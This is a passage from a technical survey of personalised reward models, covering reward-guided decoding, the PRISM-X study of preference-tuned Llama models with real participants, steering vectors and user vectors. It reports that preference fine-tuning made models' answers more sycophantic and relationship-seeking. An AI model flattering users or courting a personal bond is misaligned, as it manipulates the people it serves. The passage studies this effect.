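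| Text | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete short answer | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Complete long answer | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Opening of the short answer | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Opening of the long answer | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both models have the same loss on this pair, rank it correctly and would pick the short answer in best-of-2 sampling. During reward-guided decoding, however, A scores the opening of the short answer 1.3 higher than that of the long one, while B scores the opening of the long answer 0.8 higher. In the extreme case Rashid and colleagues describe, every partial answer scores zero, so the reward has no influence until the last token.

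The proof shows what can happen but not how often it does. A real reward model uses the same network to score partial and complete answers, so its scores for partial answers are unlikely to be entirely arbitrary. LoRE's 81% policy accuracy on TLDR shows that these scores can be useful.

Rashid and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training on partial answers. They cut both answers in a pair to the same length and kept the original labels, so the beginning of the chosen answer is labelled as better than the beginning of the rejected one. With enough data, the difference in score between two openings reflects how likely an answer with one opening is to be preferred to an answer with the other. This can't help when the feature a user prefers appears only later in the answer. For example, if a short and a long answer begin with the same ten words, any reward model must score those ten words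 the same.

Their method, PARGS, was compared with ARGS and with best-of-10 sampling, using general reward models and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Task | PARGS against ARGS | PARGS against best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Won 73%, lost 27% | Won 55%, lost 45% |
| Dialogue | Won 49%, lost 40% | Won 36%, lost 53% |
| Varied instructions | Won 42%, lost 35% | Won 29%, lost 52% |

Training on partial answers helped, especially with summaries, but best-of-10 was still better for the two more conversational tasks. PARGS also chooses tokens at random in proportion to their scores, while ARGS always takes the highest-scoring one. When both took the highest-scoring token in dialogue, their average rewards were equal, so some of PARGS's advantage came from the random choice.

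GenARM was designed to score individual tokens, but it still didn't improve the titles in Pref-LaMP with the larger language models. Unfinished answers therefore explain only part of the weak relation between ranking accuracy and what the model writes.

### One personalised model, used both ways

The cleanest comparison uses the same personalised scores for best-of-N sampling and for guidance. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) trained a network of 2.8 million parameters for both uses. The network takes as input Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's internal activations for the question, the user's profile and the answer, and predicts how closely the answer matches the user's reference text. ROUGE-L measures this match using the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order.

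The network guides the language model only where the model is uncertain about the next token, shifting the probabilities towards tokens that should raise the predicted match. This method differs from ARGS but also relies on scores for unfinished text.

On seven of nine datasets, guidance was about as good as picking the best of one to four answers. It beat best-of-64 when paraphrasing tweets (0.426 against 0.412) and was worse than a single random answer for news headlines (0.136 against 0.144). The same network was therefore usually much more effective at choosing among 64 complete answers than at guiding generation. But the language model has to write all 64, and *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* rules out best-of-N for this reason.

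Best-of-N doesn't help if the reward model's scores don't match the user's preferences. Ma and colleagues compared each reward model with an ideal selector that always picks the answer closest to the user's text. With 64 candidates, the best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of the ideal selector's improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On academic titles, where the data come from the same source as Pref-LaMP, one general reward model's picks got worse by 0.038 ROUGE-L as the number of candidates grew. The small network achieved much more of the ideal selector's improvement, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned for each dataset achieved between 22% and 70% of it.

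These shares probably underestimate the reward models, because the ideal selector has access to the user's text and so benefits from chance matches in wording that no reward model could predict. Also, the reference texts for the three question-answering datasets are the chosen answers from *Personalized RewardBench*, written by Gemini 3 Flash rather than by the users.

Ma and colleagues compared their network with VPL, PAL, PReF, LoRE and GPO, all of which learned from the user's own labelled pairs, on three datasets of product and business recommendations. The most important result for personalisation is that giving each user someone else's parameters or examples changed the ROUGE-L of the selected answers by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, including their own.

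Ma and colleagues explain this by noting that the language model had the user's profile when it wrote the 64 candidates, so all of them were already personalised. The reward model only had to find the one most like a typical reference text. On such a test, a reward model can therefore improve the text even when its information about the user barely affects the quality of what it selects.

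## Personalised fine-tuning tested on real people

In most of the experiments so far, language models either played the users or judged the text. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on the earlier choices of people who had contributed to PRISM, then asked the same people to judge the resulting models. The study uses no separate reward model, so it provides only indirect evidence about the scores of personalised reward models.

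### The participants and their earlier choices

PRISM contains the choices of 1,500 people from 75 countries, collected in 2023. Each person described how they wanted an AI model to behave, answered questions about themselves and then had about five conversations. In each conversation, they rated up to four models' answers to their first message, continued with the highest-rated model, and rated two of its answers at each later turn. The models had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words.

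In September 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, took part in the new experiment. About 42% were born in the UK or the US. Daily use of language models among them had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% in the meantime.

### Four models

Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **Base** is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training.
- **Pooled** is the same model fine-tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on everyone's PRISM choices.
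- **Individual** is fine-tuned on the same choices but also has a set of weights for each person.
- **Prompted** has no further training but receives information about the user in its prompt. Participants were split at random between an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter version, and between a prompt with only demographic details and one that added a summary of their past choices and stated preferences.

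The individual model uses a method called P-DPO. It places ten learned vectors in front of the prompt, where they act like ten extra tokens. Each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, much as users in Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model share features but have their own weights. For a preference pair from user u, the margin of the implicit reward is

m(u) = β · log[π(y⁺ | x, u) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x, u) / π₀(y⁻ | x)],

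and the loss is

loss = −average of [α · log σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) · log σ(m(u₀))].

Here u₀ is a generic user. The first term fits the choice using the person's own vectors, the second fits it using vectors shared by everyone, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

### One message, then four conversations

Participants had a conversation in each of four domains, in random order. Three came from PRISM: anything they liked, something related to their values, and something controversial where they live. The fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new.

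Participants began by writing one message, reading all four models' answers to it, and picking the answer they liked most and the one that felt most personalised. These four answers shared the same context, as the answers in a preference pair do. Participants then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, sending each model about three messages. The conversations soon diverged, so later judgements also depend on what the person said to each model. Someone who liked a model's first answer might write more to it and get better answers.

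After the conversations, participants ranked the models and rated each from 0 to 100. The table compares the models with Base. "Relative choice" is how often people ranked a model first divided by how often they ranked Base first, after adjustment for technical errors.

| Model | Opening answer chosen | Relative choice, opening | Relative choice, after conversation | Rating compared with Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
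| Individual | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.6 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat Base, by a wider margin after the conversation than after the opening answer. Most of the benefit came from fine-tuning on everyone's choices. The individual weights added only 1.5 rating points, and the two fine-tuned models did not differ significantly in how often they ranked first after the conversation (p = 0.31).

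Even the individual model's 1.5-point lead over the pooled model is uncertain. In 6.7% of conversations, an error message replaced at least one answer, most often with the pooled model. An error on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues adjust for errors statistically, but they also report results without the affected data. In those results, the lead shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.9 points, depending on how much data they remove. Both models still lead Base in every version of the analysis.

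Prompting did poorly mainly because of the larger model, not because personalisation failed. The 70-billion-parameter version scored about 6 points lower than the 8-billion one. According to the study's regression tables, the smaller version scored only about a point below Base, which is the same model without the user information, so the information made little difference.

### Differences between domains

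These are the rating differences from Base in each domain, calculated from the study's regression results:

| Domain | Pooled | Individual | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | +4.0 | +3.7 | −4.3 |
| Values | +4.9 | +6.7 | −4.9 |
| Controversy | +4.7 | +7.5 | −3.1 |
| Emotional wellbeing (new) | +3.7 | +5.3 | −2.2 |

The individual model did no better than the pooled one in unguided conversations but led by 2.7 points on controversial topics, as one would expect if individual preferences matter most where people disagree. However, none of the differences between domains is statistically significant, and each has a margin of error of almost 4 points. The advantage of fine-tuning extended to emotional wellbeing, although the training data did not include that domain.

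### Whether people recognised the model fitted to them

Participants could hardly tell the individual model from the pooled one. They picked the individual model's opening answer as the most personalised 1.62 times as often as Base's, and the pooled model's 1.51 times as often, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.22). After the conversation, they rated the individual model 1.5 points higher for seeming to know their preferences, which was barely significant. The prompted model came last, although it had information about them.

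In 79.4% of cases, people picked the same opening answer as their favourite and as the most personalised. They may have judged an answer to be personalised because they liked it, or liked it because it seemed personalised. Either way, a user's impression that a model is personalised to them is weak evidence that it is.

### Why the individual weights added so little

Personalisation can help only where users disagree. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared personalised reward models on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement. They measured how often the majority's choice matched each user's own:

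| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Majority matches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated, with deliberately opposed tastes | 100% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated by eight reward models | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Five human annotators | 49% | 81–87% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, nearly all the methods, including a shared reward model, performed about the same. The best method overall was a reward-model version of the two-part loss behind P-DPO, so the small gain in PRISM-X probably doesn't mean the method can't learn individual tastes. The returning participants may simply have agreed on much of what makes an answer good. This would fit the earlier finding that personalised reward models ranked PRISM pairs no better than a shared one.

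Two other explanations are possible. Five conversations per person may be too few to learn someone's taste. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may adapt to people through their messages. If people who ask about a certain topic tend to like a certain kind of answer, the model can learn this without data on who is asking.

### Old preferences in new conversations

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list the unstated premises behind training on human preferences. One is that reward functions still work when people's preferences shift over time and between contexts. Reinforcement learning inherited this premise from control problems, such as minimising a machine's energy use, where the same state and action always earn the same reward. People's preferences drift, and they can depend on how an interface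 presents the options. Judging many answers in a row might even change what a person prefers, although training treats the judgements as independent. Lambert and colleagues do not measure how much harm these mismatches cause.

PRISM-X provides some evidence that what models learn from all participants' choices remains useful when the context changes. The models were fine-tuned on choices participants made in 2023 between short answers from older language models. About two years later, the same people still preferred the fine-tuned models, in new conversations and on a new topic.

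The evidence is much weaker for what the models had learned about each person. The individual model's small lead over the pooled model could come from the person's own weights, but the two models also differ in their loss and in the ten extra vectors. To separate these effects, some participants would have to talk to the individual model with another person's weights or with generic weights. Ma and colleagues made a similar swap when selecting answers and found almost no effect.

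The study also can't show which changes in context matter, because time, topic, conversation length and the participants' experience with AI all changed together, and the models wrote new answers each time. A test for unwarranted or missed changes would have to keep two answers fixed and vary one part of the context. P-DPO's margin m(u) would make such a test possible.

### How stable people's own choices are

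A reward model can't predict a person's choices perfectly if the person would choose differently when asked again. Dong and colleagues therefore describe the room for personalisation as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the user's own consistency. They couldn't measure this consistency. Their simulated users were perfectly consistent by design, and the TL;DR annotators' consistency is unknown. They suggest that people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, but they base this on a reliability coefficient for survey scales, which doesn't measure how often a person would repeat a choice.

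PRISM-X gives a rough measure of how consistent people's own judgements are, because participants both ranked and rated the same four conversations within minutes. The model they ranked first was also their highest rated in only 68.8% of cases. The average Kendall's τ between the two orders was 0.57, which means that, if ties are ignored, people put about 78.5% of pairs of models in the same order both times.

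This sets an approximate limit on accuracy. Suppose that each judgement matches the person's settled preference with probability q, independently of the other. The two judgements then agree if both match it or neither does:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)², so q = ½ · (1 + √(2 · agreement − 1)).

With an agreement of 0.785, q is about 0.88, so even a reward model that matched the person's settled preferences exactly would predict only 88% of their judgements. This assumes that people are equally unreliable on every pair. If they were instead certain about 57% of pairs and guessed on the other 43%, the agreement would be the same, but the best possible accuracy would be 78.5%.

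These figures apply to whole conversations and compare two ways of asking, which may lower the agreement. But people could remember their ranking when they gave the ratings, which may raise it. A reward model that scores 75% on such choices could therefore be closer to the limit than it looks.

People's general wishes for how AI should behave seem stable over the longer term. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their 2023 descriptions of how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Just under half edited the text, mostly in small ways, and some edits made a rule depend on the topic or task. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

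But people tend to agree with their own words when they see them again, and knowing that someone wants honest answers does little to predict which of two honest answers they will choose. Nobody asked the participants to judge their 2023 answers again, so it is unknown whether their actual choices stayed stable over the two years.

### Simulated users in place of people

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The model received the person's demographic details, their description of their values and their wishes for AI behaviour. In one version, it ranked the four conversations that the real person had held. In another, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

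| Comparison with the person's ranking | Kendall's τ | Same model first |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user, its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Guessing | 0 | 25% |

The simulated users matched people much better on averages. Their overall scores for the four models had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with people's, though a correlation across only four models is easy to inflate. In the comparison that matters most for personalisation, the simulated users put the pooled model ahead of the individual one when they judged the real conversations.

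The low agreement in the second version is partly expected, because the person and the simulated user judged different conversations. In the first version, which is a fairer test, the simulated user still identified the person's favourite only 40% of the time.

The order of the models was one clear source of error. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position top in 44.9% of cases and the model in the last position top in 7.2%. For people, the shares were 24.1% and 28.6%. A model's position is no reason to rank it higher or lower, so this bias must have distorted many of GPT-4o's rankings. Randomising the order cancels the bias in the averages but not in individual judgements, which helps explain why the averages matched so much better.

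The simulated users also talked differently from real people. They favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users resembled one another much more than real people did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model rated the simulated users' messages 3.4 for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), compared with 1.2 for real people's.

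When a real person became more sycophantic, the model's next answer tended to become more sycophantic too, but when a simulated user did, the next answer tended to become less sycophantic. Tests with simulated users can therefore misrepresent how a model behaves over a conversation, even if they rank the models correctly. Newer models or specially trained simulators may imitate people better than GPT-4o with a written profile.

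### Side effects of learning from preferences

The fine-tuned models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for Base and 262 for the prompted model. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Length alone would therefore give the fine-tuned models an odds ratio of about 1.25 over Base (1.57^0.49), compared with the observed 1.31 and 1.46. It would give the prompted model 0.82, close to the observed 0.80. Verhoeven and colleagues had already found that reward models trained on PRISM favour longer answers. After adjustment for length, the individual model kept a significant lead over Base, while the pooled model's lead shrank more.

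Fine-tuning also changed the style of the answers. GPT-5.4 scored them from 1 to 10, and the fine-tuned models averaged 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking, which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences. They also gave more specific answers, by 0.46 points. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of each trait, even at equal length:

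| Trait | Increase after fine-tuning | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

If these associations were causal, specificity would have contributed more to the fine-tuned models' ratings than sycophancy and relationship-seeking together. The study didn't test this, and it didn't follow people long enough to see whether the flattery harmed them. The analysis also groups the pooled and individual models together, so we can't attribute these changes to personalisation.

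Dong and colleagues found a different side effect in personalised reward models themselves. They took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices, and tested it on RewardBench. For users from P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, the model predicted the user's choices better, but its accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. For the TL;DR annotators, neither changed much.

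Some of this loss may come from further training on a narrow dataset, regardless of whose choices it contains. The stable results on TL;DR, which contains only summaries, suggest that narrow data don't always cause such a loss. Fine-tuning the same reward model on the majority's choices from P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM would show how much of the loss comes from fitting one user.

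## Steering a model toward a user's preferences across tasks

The individual models in *PRISM-X* needed training on each person's choices. Activation steering avoids this training because a developer can calculate a steering vector directly from examples. But a vector made from one kind of text may not work for another. None of the experiments below tests whether a personalised reward model's rankings adapt when the context changes, so they provide only indirect evidence about such models.

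### From contrasting examples to a vector

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, use a standard recipe. For a trait such as brevity, it works like this:

1. A language model answers general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. Some instructions tell it to show the trait and others tell it to avoid it.
2. At one layer of the model, the experimenters average the activations over all tokens of the answers with the trait (h₊) and of those without it (h₋). The steering vector is the difference:

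   v = h₊ − h₋.
3. When the model later writes something new, they add the vector to its activations at that layer, with a strength α:

   h ← h + α · v.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers (the values here are invented). If activations average (0.9, 0.2) for brief answers and (0.1, 0.4) for the others, subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (0.8, −0.2). Adding this vector with α = 2 changes an activation of (0.5, 0.5) to (2.1, 0.1). Both sets answer the same questions, so their subject matter should mostly cancel in the subtraction.

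Steering affects the next token differently from a reward. Reward-guided decoding changes the log odds between two possible tokens by λ times the difference between their rewards. A small steering vector changes them by about

α · (g₁ − g₂) · v,

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two tokens' scores with respect to the activations. These gradients depend on the prompt and on the text so far, so the same vector can have a strong effect in one task and almost none in another. A reward model's scores also vary with the context, but its training ties them to choices that somebody made. Nothing ties a steering vector's effect to a preference outside the examples it came from.

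A fixed vector keeps steering the model even when the preference no longer applies. If a user who likes short answers asks for a full explanation, a separate mechanism has to turn the vector off.

### Which traits respond

Subbiah and colleagues made vectors for 36 traits from PLUME, a benchmark of preferences about how to write summaries and emails, and used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they tried two layers and a range of strengths on five questions, then kept the setting that gave the strongest trait expression with an average coherence of at least 75. GPT-4.1-mini scored both trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100.

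Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, words in capitals, and formal and informal tone were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Rhyme, conditional sentences, question-and-answer structure, third-person perspective, and tweet and screenplay styles were among the ten least effective. Some vectors worked well in only one model, such as those for emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama.

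Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that models often show anyway and that affect the whole text. Rhyme fits this explanation because it matters mainly at the ends of lines. The screenplay and the third-person perspective fit it less well because they affect the whole text.

### From short questions to summaries and emails

Subbiah and colleagues then used the same vectors for 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries, which they attribute to summarisation being an impersonal task. In both models, second-person narrative and a structure with headers transferred poorly, while tweet style became much stronger, perhaps because a summary already resembles a tweet more than an answer to a general question does.

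The judge and the rating scale changed along with the task. GPT-4.1-mini rated the short answers from 0 to 100, whereas GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on the judge as well as the task.

The way they chose the settings could also exaggerate the loss. The setting that scores highest on five questions probably owes a little of its score to luck, so its score would tend to fall even on new questions of the same kind. Having GPT-4o judge answers to such questions would separate the effect of the new task from the other two. No human rated any of the texts.

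### Several preferences at once

Most users have more than one preference, so Subbiah and colleagues also combined vectors. The table shows the results for two vectors on the original short questions, with trait expression first and coherence second.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap between the vectors, then add them | 46.8 / 36.8 | 56.5 / 56.0 |
| Add each vector at a different layer | 49.9 / 40.5 | 53.0 / 47.7 |
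| Average the vectors at their tuned strengths | 45.4 / 47.9 | 52.3 / 65.0 |
| Average vectors of equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 / 97.0 | 46.2 / 94.5 |
| Average vectors of equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 / 75.9 | 49.2 / 87.6 |

Trait expression was between 16 and 40 points lower than with one vector. Only the equal-length methods kept average coherence above 75.

Those methods may be more coherent simply because they steer less strongly. They scale each vector to length 1, average them and multiply by a fixed α:

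h ← h + α · (1/n) · Σ vⱼ / ‖vⱼ‖.

Subbiah and colleagues set α to twice the average length of a steering vector, so with two vectors, each contributes about one average length. The individually tuned strengths could reach 5.5 times a vector's own length.

The formula also helps to explain the results with more vectors. On the summaries and emails, most methods barely expressed the traits, or scored below zero, once there were four vectors. Yet the equal-length methods became more coherent as the number of vectors grew. With n vectors and a fixed α, each vector's share of the push is α/n. If the vectors are at right angles, the total push has length α/√n, so going from one vector to four reduces each trait's share to a quarter and the total push to half.

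If the four vectors were at right angles, giving each its full push α would require a total push of 2α. Raising α to restore the traits therefore disturbs the model more. Real vectors aren't exactly at right angles, so similar traits may reinforce each other and opposed ones may cancel.

Steering a model too strongly ruins its text. In the bachelor's thesis *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. Perplexity rose from 7.7 without steering to 48,581 at the highest strength, where the model repeated itself.

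### A new vector for each question

A journalist might write playful headlines about films and sober ones about disasters. A single steering vector for this journalist would average the two styles. In *Fleet Pilot*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) assemble a new vector for each question from the parts of the user's history that resemble the question.

Their method, FleetPilot, takes each past question together with its recorded answer and has the model read them twice. The first time, the prompt also contains related items from the same user's history. The second time, these items come from other users. FleetPilot averages the activations over the answer's tokens in each case and subtracts:

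v = average with the user's context − average with other users' context.

The question and answer are identical both times, so any difference must come from the surrounding context. FleetPilot stores two such vectors for each past item, one from the activations after a layer's attention step and one from the output of the small network that follows it. For a new question, it finds the most similar past items, averages their vectors and adds the averages at the same two points. The prompt also includes text from the user's history.

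The user's context is on the same topic as the question, but the other users' context generally isn't, so a vector may partly represent the context's relevance instead of the user's taste. Du and colleagues acknowledge that differences in topic, length and facts could affect the vector. Taking the contrasting items from other users who wrote about the same topic would be a stricter control.

FleetPilot was tested with 200 users on news headlines, abstracts of academic papers and a web task in which the model chooses a function to call and fills in its parameters. The ROUGE-1 scores, given here on a scale from 0 to 1, measure how similar each text is to the user's own.

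| Method | Headlines, ROUGE-1 | Abstracts, ROUGE-1 | Web task, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past examples in the prompt, best number | 0.1665 | 0.3771 | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning for each user (OPPU) | 0.1779 | 0.3848 | 83.9% |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.1672 | 0.3906 | 82.8% |
| Best earlier steering method in each column | 0.1714 | 0.3954 | 85.0% |
| FleetPilot | 0.1816 | 0.3990 | 85.7% |

FleetPilot scores highest in every column, but only by about 0.004 in ROUGE-1 and 0.7 percentage points in accuracy. Du and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.001), but users may not notice them.

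Du and colleagues also claim a strong advantage for FleetPilot when there is little data, but their results with about six past abstracts per user show little difference between the methods. FleetPilot scored 0.3920 in ROUGE-1, against 0.3908 for an earlier steering method. The earlier method was slightly ahead in ROUGE-L, and SynthesizeMe was ahead in METEOR, another measure of overlap.

FleetPilot had the highest ROUGE-1 on headlines from each of three periods, by 0.002 to 0.013. Du and colleagues present this as robustness to changing preferences, but they didn't measure whether the writers' preferences changed, and the news also changed between periods.

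It is also unclear how much FleetPilot benefits from choosing vectors for each question, because no earlier steering method differs from it only in that respect. Comparing it with a version that uses the average of all the user's FleetPilot vectors for every question would isolate the benefit.

### User vectors learned from follow-up messages

A vector can also be learned from a user's reactions, so errors in reading those reactions affect it. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) learned vectors this way and tested the effect of noisy rewards. Their vectors influence which stored preferences go into the prompt and don't directly change the model's activations.

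The assistant stores preferences as notes with a condition and an action, for example "when solving algebra, show each step". For each new message, it retrieves up to 64 notes and gives each one the score

score = relevance to the message + z · m,

where z is the user's vector and m is the note's. The three highest-scoring notes go into the prompt, along with a few preferences that always apply. The user's vector combines a long-term part, which carries over between sessions, with a short-term part that starts again in each session.

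**From message to reward.** The user's next message determines a reward r between −1 and 1. Words such as "incorrect" and "redo" lower it, while "thanks" and "continue" raise it. If the user changes the subject, the reward shrinks towards zero. The long-term vector then changes by

z ← z + η · g · (r − b) · (m̄ − μ).

Here m̄ is the average vector of the notes the assistant used, μ is the average vector of all retrieved notes weighted by their chance of selection, b is the user's average recent reward, and η is the step size. A better reaction than usual moves z towards the notes used, and a worse one moves it away.

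Matching keywords can give the wrong idea of how a user feels. Someone who writes "So my own solution was incorrect, that explains it" may be satisfied, even though the message contains the negative word "incorrect". Even when the user is unhappy, the notes may not be the cause, because the language model could have had the right notes and still made a mistake.

The gating factor g estimates how much the choice of notes contributed to the reaction. After a strongly negative reward, g is 0.9 if no note resembled the message, since the assistant probably retrieved the wrong ones. If a note did match, g is only 0.2, because the language model is more likely to have caused the reaction. After a strongly positive reward, g is 0.6 with a matching note and 0.3 without one. In other cases it is 0.5. With r = −1, b = 0 and η = 0.01, the coefficient of (m̄ − μ) is −0.009 when no note matched and −0.002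 when one did.

Hao and colleagues replayed saved conversations with altered rules and compared the resulting long-term vectors with the originals:

| Altered rule | Change in length | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the negative keywords removed | 0% | 1.00 |
| Threshold for a change of subject moved | 0% | 1.00 |
| Gate's similarity thresholds moved | 0% | 1.00 |
| Rewards limited to between −0.5 and 0.5 | +30% | 0.49 |
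| Noisy negative keywords added | +109% | 0.18 |
| Gate fixed at 0.5 | +168% | 0.44 |
| No gate (g = 1) | +454% | 0.41 |

They conclude that the vectors are robust to moderate changes in the reward rules but depend on the gate. Without the gate, the vectors were more than five times as long and pointed about 66 degrees away from the originals.

The evidence for robustness is weaker than it looks. A change of exactly 0% suggests that those edits altered few or no rewards in the saved conversations, perhaps because the removed keywords hardly occurred. Adding noisy keywords did alter the rewards, and turned the vectors further than removing the gate did.

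Limiting the rewards probably had its effect through the gate. The gate differs from 0.5 only for rewards below −0.5 or above 0.5, so the limit keeps it at 0.5. Fixing the gate at 0.5 gave an average length of 0.771. Halving all the rewards as well would give about 0.386, close to the 0.374 that Hao and colleagues measured with the limit.

Some of the added length is also expected, because the gate never exceeds 0.9, so removing it makes every step larger. The change in direction is better evidence that the noise altered what the vectors had learned. But the cosine measures each vector's similarity to the original one, not to the user's true preferences. In the main experiment, the similarity of two users' preferences had a correlation of only 0.04 with the similarity of their vectors, so the original vectors may not be a very accurate standard.

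A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, simulated the users in 60 sessions for each of 60 profiles. With user vectors, the assistant solved 55.2% of the mathematics and coding tasks and ran out of turns in 26.4% of sessions. Without them, the same system solved 52.0% and ran out of turns in 44.3%. An assistant with no memory solved 54.3% and ran out of turns in 29.2%. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the harm that badly chosen notes can do. The replay produced no new answers, so it measured the effect of noisy rewards on the vectors, not on the text.

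### How post-training can weaken steering by context

Putting the right preference in the prompt helps only if the model can act on it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that post-training towards one point of view can weaken this ability, which they call in-context steerability. They distinguish this ability from the model's default, which is the answer it gives when the prompt doesn't mention a point of view.

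The questions come from CDEval, a dataset of everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable options, which reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each value. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the chosen option, on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

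The test questions included two areas of life that were absent from training, work and family. Each steerability prompt described one end of the value and included an instruction to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching option for both ends, so a model that always gave its trained answer scored zero.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all test questions. Their steerability started high but fell as training continued, and Llama-3.1's was close to zero by the end. Steerability also fell under DPO and RLHF, and it fell further with a weaker KL penalty at the same number of training steps. When steering failed, the models chose the trained option whichever side the prompt asked for.

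To test whether the models were unable or unwilling to adopt a given point of view, Dierking and colleagues also asked them which option expressed it, without asking them to adopt it. This ability declined at about the same rate as steerability. They then fine-tuned the final Llama-3.1 models only on recognition questions of this kind. Recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default answers mostly stayed the same.

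The prompts for the two tasks were almost identical, so training on one may have taught the other directly. Recognition scores were near zero, whereas random answers would be right for both ends 25% of the time. The models may have learned to pick the trained option in any multiple-choice question of this kind, without losing their understanding of the other side. This would fit the quick recovery and the free-text results, where steerability declined later and some models could still argue for a side whose option they no longer chose.

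In the standard runs, every label favoured the same side, so the training signal was consistent and an inconsistent reward didn't cause this loss. A reward with perfectly stable rankings can therefore still produce a language model that misses changes of context, if the reward never favours the other side when the context requires it.

Some of the RLHF runs also reversed the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions, to represent disagreement between people. If the reward model averages over the conflicting labels instead of memorising them, the Bradley-Terry margin for the majority side is log(0.75/0.25), about 1.10, with 25% reversed and log(0.55/0.45), about 0.20, with 45% reversed. The reversals weaken the pressure toward the majority side but don't change its direction. At the optimum, even the smaller margin multiplies the odds of choosing the majority side by exp(0.20/β),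 about 7.4 at β = 0.1, so a model that started evenly split would choose that side 88% of the time.

Random labels also differ from a reward model that reverses its ranking after a harmless rewording. To isolate the effect of these reversals, an experimenter could train two language models with the same KL penalty, each using a different reward model. The reward models would have the same average margins, but only one would reverse some of its rankings when the wording changed.

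The result applies most directly to training on pooled preferences. A personalised reward model that favours each side for the users who take it would include both sides in training, along with information about when each is right. Dierking and colleagues didn't test whether this prevents the loss.

They did propose a way to keep the default answers varied, which adds a penalty when the mix of viewpoints departs from a target. For one prompt, the best share for a viewpoint s is proportional to

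p(s)^(1−w) · q(s)^w,

where p(s) is its share after ordinary RLHF, q(s) is its target share, and w depends on the strengths of the two penalties. If ordinary RLHF gives two viewpoints 99% and 1%, the target is an even split and w is 0.5, the smaller share rises to about 9%. In a preliminary test with two pairs of values, this approach moved the default mix for one value closer to its target while the reward pushed the model to one side of the other. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether it also preserves steerability.
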